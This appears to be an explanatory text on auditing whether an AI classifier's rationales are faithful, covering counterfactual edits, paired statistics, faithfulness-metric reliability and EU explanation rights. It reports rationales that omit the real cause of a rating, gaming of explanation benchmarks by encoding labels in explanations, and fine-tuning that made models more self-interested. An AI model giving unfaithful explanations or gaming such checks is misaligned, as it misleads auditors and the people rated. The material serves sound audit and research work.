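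A harmless paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each prompt until the share of changed tokens (words or word fragments) was close to the share in the edited version. Turning the nurse into a bartender changes words in two of her five sentences, so a paraphrase that only replaces "garden" with "yard" changes too little text to be a good control.

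### An audit of 300 texts

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often occupation affects the conscientiousness label when the rationale doesn't mention it. They draw 300 texts at random, one per person, from those the classifier handles in normal use. In each text, the writer states an occupation other than bartender and the rationale leaves it out.

Before running any tests, the auditor writes down the edits, the controls and the threshold for failure. The system fails if changing the occupation flips the label at least 5 percentage points more often than a harmless paraphrase does. If the auditor chose the threshold afterwards, they could make almost any result a pass or a fail.

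The classifier then labels each original text and three further versions. The table shows how many labels differ from the original ones.

| Version | Labels flipped | Share (%) | 95 per cent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, run again | 18 | 6 | 3 to 9 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 24 | 8 | 5 to 11 |
| Occupation changed to bartender | 54 | 18 | 14 to 22 |

For a share p of n texts, the interval is approximately

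p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For occupation, this gives 0.18 ± 0.043. If many auditors each drew their own 300 texts, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true share. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many texts.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent. If 60 people had written five texts each, and texts by the same person tended to flip together (a correlation of 0.5), the interval would widen to about 10 to 26 per cent. Paraphrases raise the same problem, since five paraphrases of the nurse's text should count as one text. Kaplan therefore treats each question, with all its paraphrases, as a single unit. Ignoring this dependence can make results look far too precise. According to *evalci*, standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those usually reported.

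### Pairing the comparison

Since 6 per cent of labels flip without any change to the text, occupation can't account for all 18 per cent. The auditor should measure the excess over 6 per cent by comparing the two results for each text. Texts near the threshold between "high" and "low" flip easily under any change, so many of the same texts will appear in both counts.

| | Same label when run again | Different label when run again |
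|---|---|---|
| Same label with new occupation | 240 | 6 |
| Different label with new occupation | 42 | 12 |

The 240 texts that never flipped and the 12 that flipped both times don't favour either explanation, so only the 48 that flipped once help us choose between them. If changing the occupation had no more effect than running the text again, about half of the 48 would have flipped only with the new occupation, but 42 did. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about one in ten million by McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired counts.

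The difference is (42 − 6)/300, or 12 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 16. If the auditor treated the results as coming from two separate groups of people, the interval would be 7 to 17.

The limit, however, applies to the difference from the paraphrases. Suppose the prediction flipped only with the new occupation for 37 texts and only with the paraphrase for seven. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 14. The system fails because the whole interval is above the limit of 5.

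Pairing helps even more with probabilities. Suppose the classifier's average probability of "high" falls from 0.58 to 0.53 when the occupation changes. The probabilities vary widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so an interval for the fall that ignores the pairing runs from 0.01 to 0.09. But if the change for each person has a standard deviation of only 0.10, the paired interval is 0.04 to 0.06. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Since a probability can change without changing the label, an auditor who can obtain probabilities should report them along with the labels.

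### Results that show no effect

Suppose the auditor also changes the writer's gender in the 300 texts and sets a limit of 5 points above the rerun rate. The gender change flips 20 labels and the reruns flip 18, and the interval for the difference is about −2 to 4 points. The whole interval is below the limit, so the auditor can report that gender has at most a small effect on the labels. With only 60 texts and two flips each from the gender change and the reruns, the difference would be zero, but the interval would extend about 7 points in both directions and wouldn't rule out an effect above the limit. Kaplan requires anyone who reports "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed.

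### Traits, text types and settings

An average can hide large differences between types of text. Suppose the 300 texts are 100 job applications, 100 forum posts and 100 diary entries, and changing the occupation flips 34, 12 and 8 labels respectively. A hospital that uses the system only on applications should use the 34 per cent rate (interval 25 to 43), not the average of 18 per cent. Each trait also needs its own result, because an occupation may affect ratings of conscientiousness but not openness.

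Kaplan found a similar problem when testing whether fine-tuning had made language models less safe. Harmful training data made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but averaging all the tests into a single score would have hidden the change.

Dividing the results creates more chances for a false alarm. Five traits, three types of text and four possible shortcuts make 60 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent threshold. The auditor should name the most important tests in advance and check any surprising result on new texts.

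The verdict applies only to the version and settings that the auditor tested. In Kaplan's experiments, a model fine-tuned on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, its behaviour steadily worsened as the share of harmful advice increased. A hospital that switches off its classifier's reasoning to save money may therefore need a new audit.

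### The verdict on the nurse's rationale

The table shows the results for the nurse's text. The noise floor is 0.02. One result, for the weak reading of the trait link, is new. It comes from a version of the text in which the nurse checks her bicycle brakes instead of the drug chart.

| Claim | Limit set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Removing a cited passage changes the probability by more than the noise floor | 0.82 → 0.74 without the drug chart; 0.82 → 0.78 without the lists | Holds, but the effect of the lists is small |
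| Direction | The probability falls | It falls in both cases | Holds |
| Trait link, strong reading | The description adds at least half as much as the trait's name | The description adds 0.03 and the name adds 0.29 | Fails |
| Trait link, weak reading | Care in another setting raises the probability, and carelessness in the same setting lowers it | 0.79 with the bicycle brakes, compared with 0.74 with no such sentence; 0.71 if she forgets to check the drug chart | Holds |
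| Completeness | No omitted feature matters more than the cited passages | 0.82 → 0.55 when she becomes a bartender | Fails |

In words, the verdict could be:

> The double check and the lists affected this rating, but only slightly. The largest influence found was the writer's work as a nurse, which the rationale omits. The classifier responds to careful behaviour but makes little use of the supplied description of conscientiousness. In 300 texts whose rationales also omitted the writer's occupation, changing the occupation flipped 18 per cent of the labels, 10 percentage points more than harmless paraphrases did (interval 6 to 14).

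The phrase "largest influence found" matters because an untested feature could have a larger effect. A single score, such as "three of five claims hold", would be less useful because it would give the direction of a small effect the same weight as the omission of the main reason.

### When tests disagree

Tests often seem to disagree because they measure different things. Deleting the sentence about the nurse's job had less than half the effect of changing the job throughout the text, because the deletion left other signs of a hospital in place. An auditor checking a claim about the influence of her occupation should rely on the larger figure.

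A consistency check can also conflict with an experiment. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) distinguishes a decision that only matches the model's stated intermediate steps from one that also changes when someone edits those steps. In PsyCoT, for example, a "high" label could match the item ratings but stay "high" after an auditor lowers them all. The experiment should then take precedence, because the model can reach a matching label directly from the text without using the ratings.

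If two experiments on the same claim still disagree, the auditor should check the controls and repeat both on new texts. If the disagreement persists, the verdict on that claim is "unresolved".

### How far to trust the tests

To check a faithfulness test, researchers need explanations they already know are faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by changing what models treat as fact. Suppose one copy of a model treats it as fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should score the first copy's explanation higher if it mentions that she is a researcher than if it mentions that she is a lawyer.

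One study applied seven faithfulness measures to two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on four tasks. Each measure's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the faithful explanation higher, so random scoring would give about 0.50. No measure did significantly better than that on every task with both models. One measure replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer. On fact-checking, it scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other. Paraphrasing the reasoning was the most dependable measure, with scores between 0.509 and 0.609, but only five of its eight scores were significantly above 0.50. Scores were not generally better with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

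Several measures scored close to zero because they have few possible scores and so produce many ties. When a measure gives both explanations the same score, the pair counts as a failure. The measure that cuts the reasoning short scored 0.030 on fact-checking when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.752 when they used the change in probability. Auditors of personality classifiers should also use probabilities where they can.

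Changing the nurse's job may still be a good test despite these results. The counterfactual measure in this experiment inserted random adjectives and adverbs, which is very different from changing a feature that the auditor has good reason to suspect. The model edits were also imperfect. In the task about capital cities, more than half of the pairs failed a check of whether the edits had worked. But the results are a good reason to first try an audit on a system where the answer is known. A developer could train a copy of the classifier to base its labels on job titles and check whether the tests detect this.

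A label's definition is a weaker kind of known answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) tests explanations of pain predictions against a pain score that researchers compute from six facial movements. The formula establishes which movements should matter, but a network could still predict the score from something else in the picture. Similarly, a scoring key specifies which questionnaire answers determine a trait score, but it can't show what a text classifier uses to predict that score.

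Developers can also game the tests. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal texts. Their method worked because shortened texts look different from whole ones. For example, a developer could train the nurse's classifier to return 0.05 for any text with a sentence missing and 0.82 for her drug chart sentence alone. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.08 to 0.77 and sufficiency would improve from 0.24 to zero, although the classifier would treat whole texts as before. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a set of measures meant to prevent such tricks, by encoding the label in the explanation.

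Deleting random sentences would expose the simple trick in the nurse's case, because the probability would fall to 0.05 every time. Natural rewrites are harder to game, since they look like ordinary inputs. The auditor should also keep the test texts secret from the developer until the audit is over.

### What to tell the people involved

The developer needs the result for each claim and examples of texts on which a claim failed. If the developer uses those texts to improve the system, the next audit needs new ones. An outside auditor checking the verdict also needs the original plan, the prompts, the model version and settings, and all the outputs, including those from tests that found nothing.

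The person assessed needs to know what affected their own rating. The hospital could tell the nurse that her occupation was the largest influence found, that the double check and the lists had smaller effects, and that her rating would probably have been much lower if she had described the same habits but said she was a bartender. The 18 per cent figure describes the system as a whole, so it can't show whether occupation changed a particular person's label. If nobody has tested a person's text, the hospital can describe what usually influences the ratings, but it shouldn't present an unchecked rationale as the reason for that person's rating.

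Even a faithful explanation doesn't justify using an invalid prediction. Suppose the developer corrected the rationale so that it gave the nurse's job as the main reason for the rating. The hospital would still need evidence that the ratings distinguish careful nurses from careless ones before using them to choose between nurses.

### Legal duties to explain in the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes its ruling in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that, under the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let the customer understand which personal data the system used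 and how.

The Court added that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test measures. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A merely plausible rationale is unlikely to describe the principles "actually applied", though the ruling doesn't prescribe a test of faithfulness.

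Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Employment is among the uses that can count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under draft guidelines that Kowalski (2026) describes in *AI Act*, having a person make the final decision doesn't change the classification.

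Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* doesn't postpone it. But the rules that classify systems such as hiring tools as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, an organization could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore gives the person no right to an explanation. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
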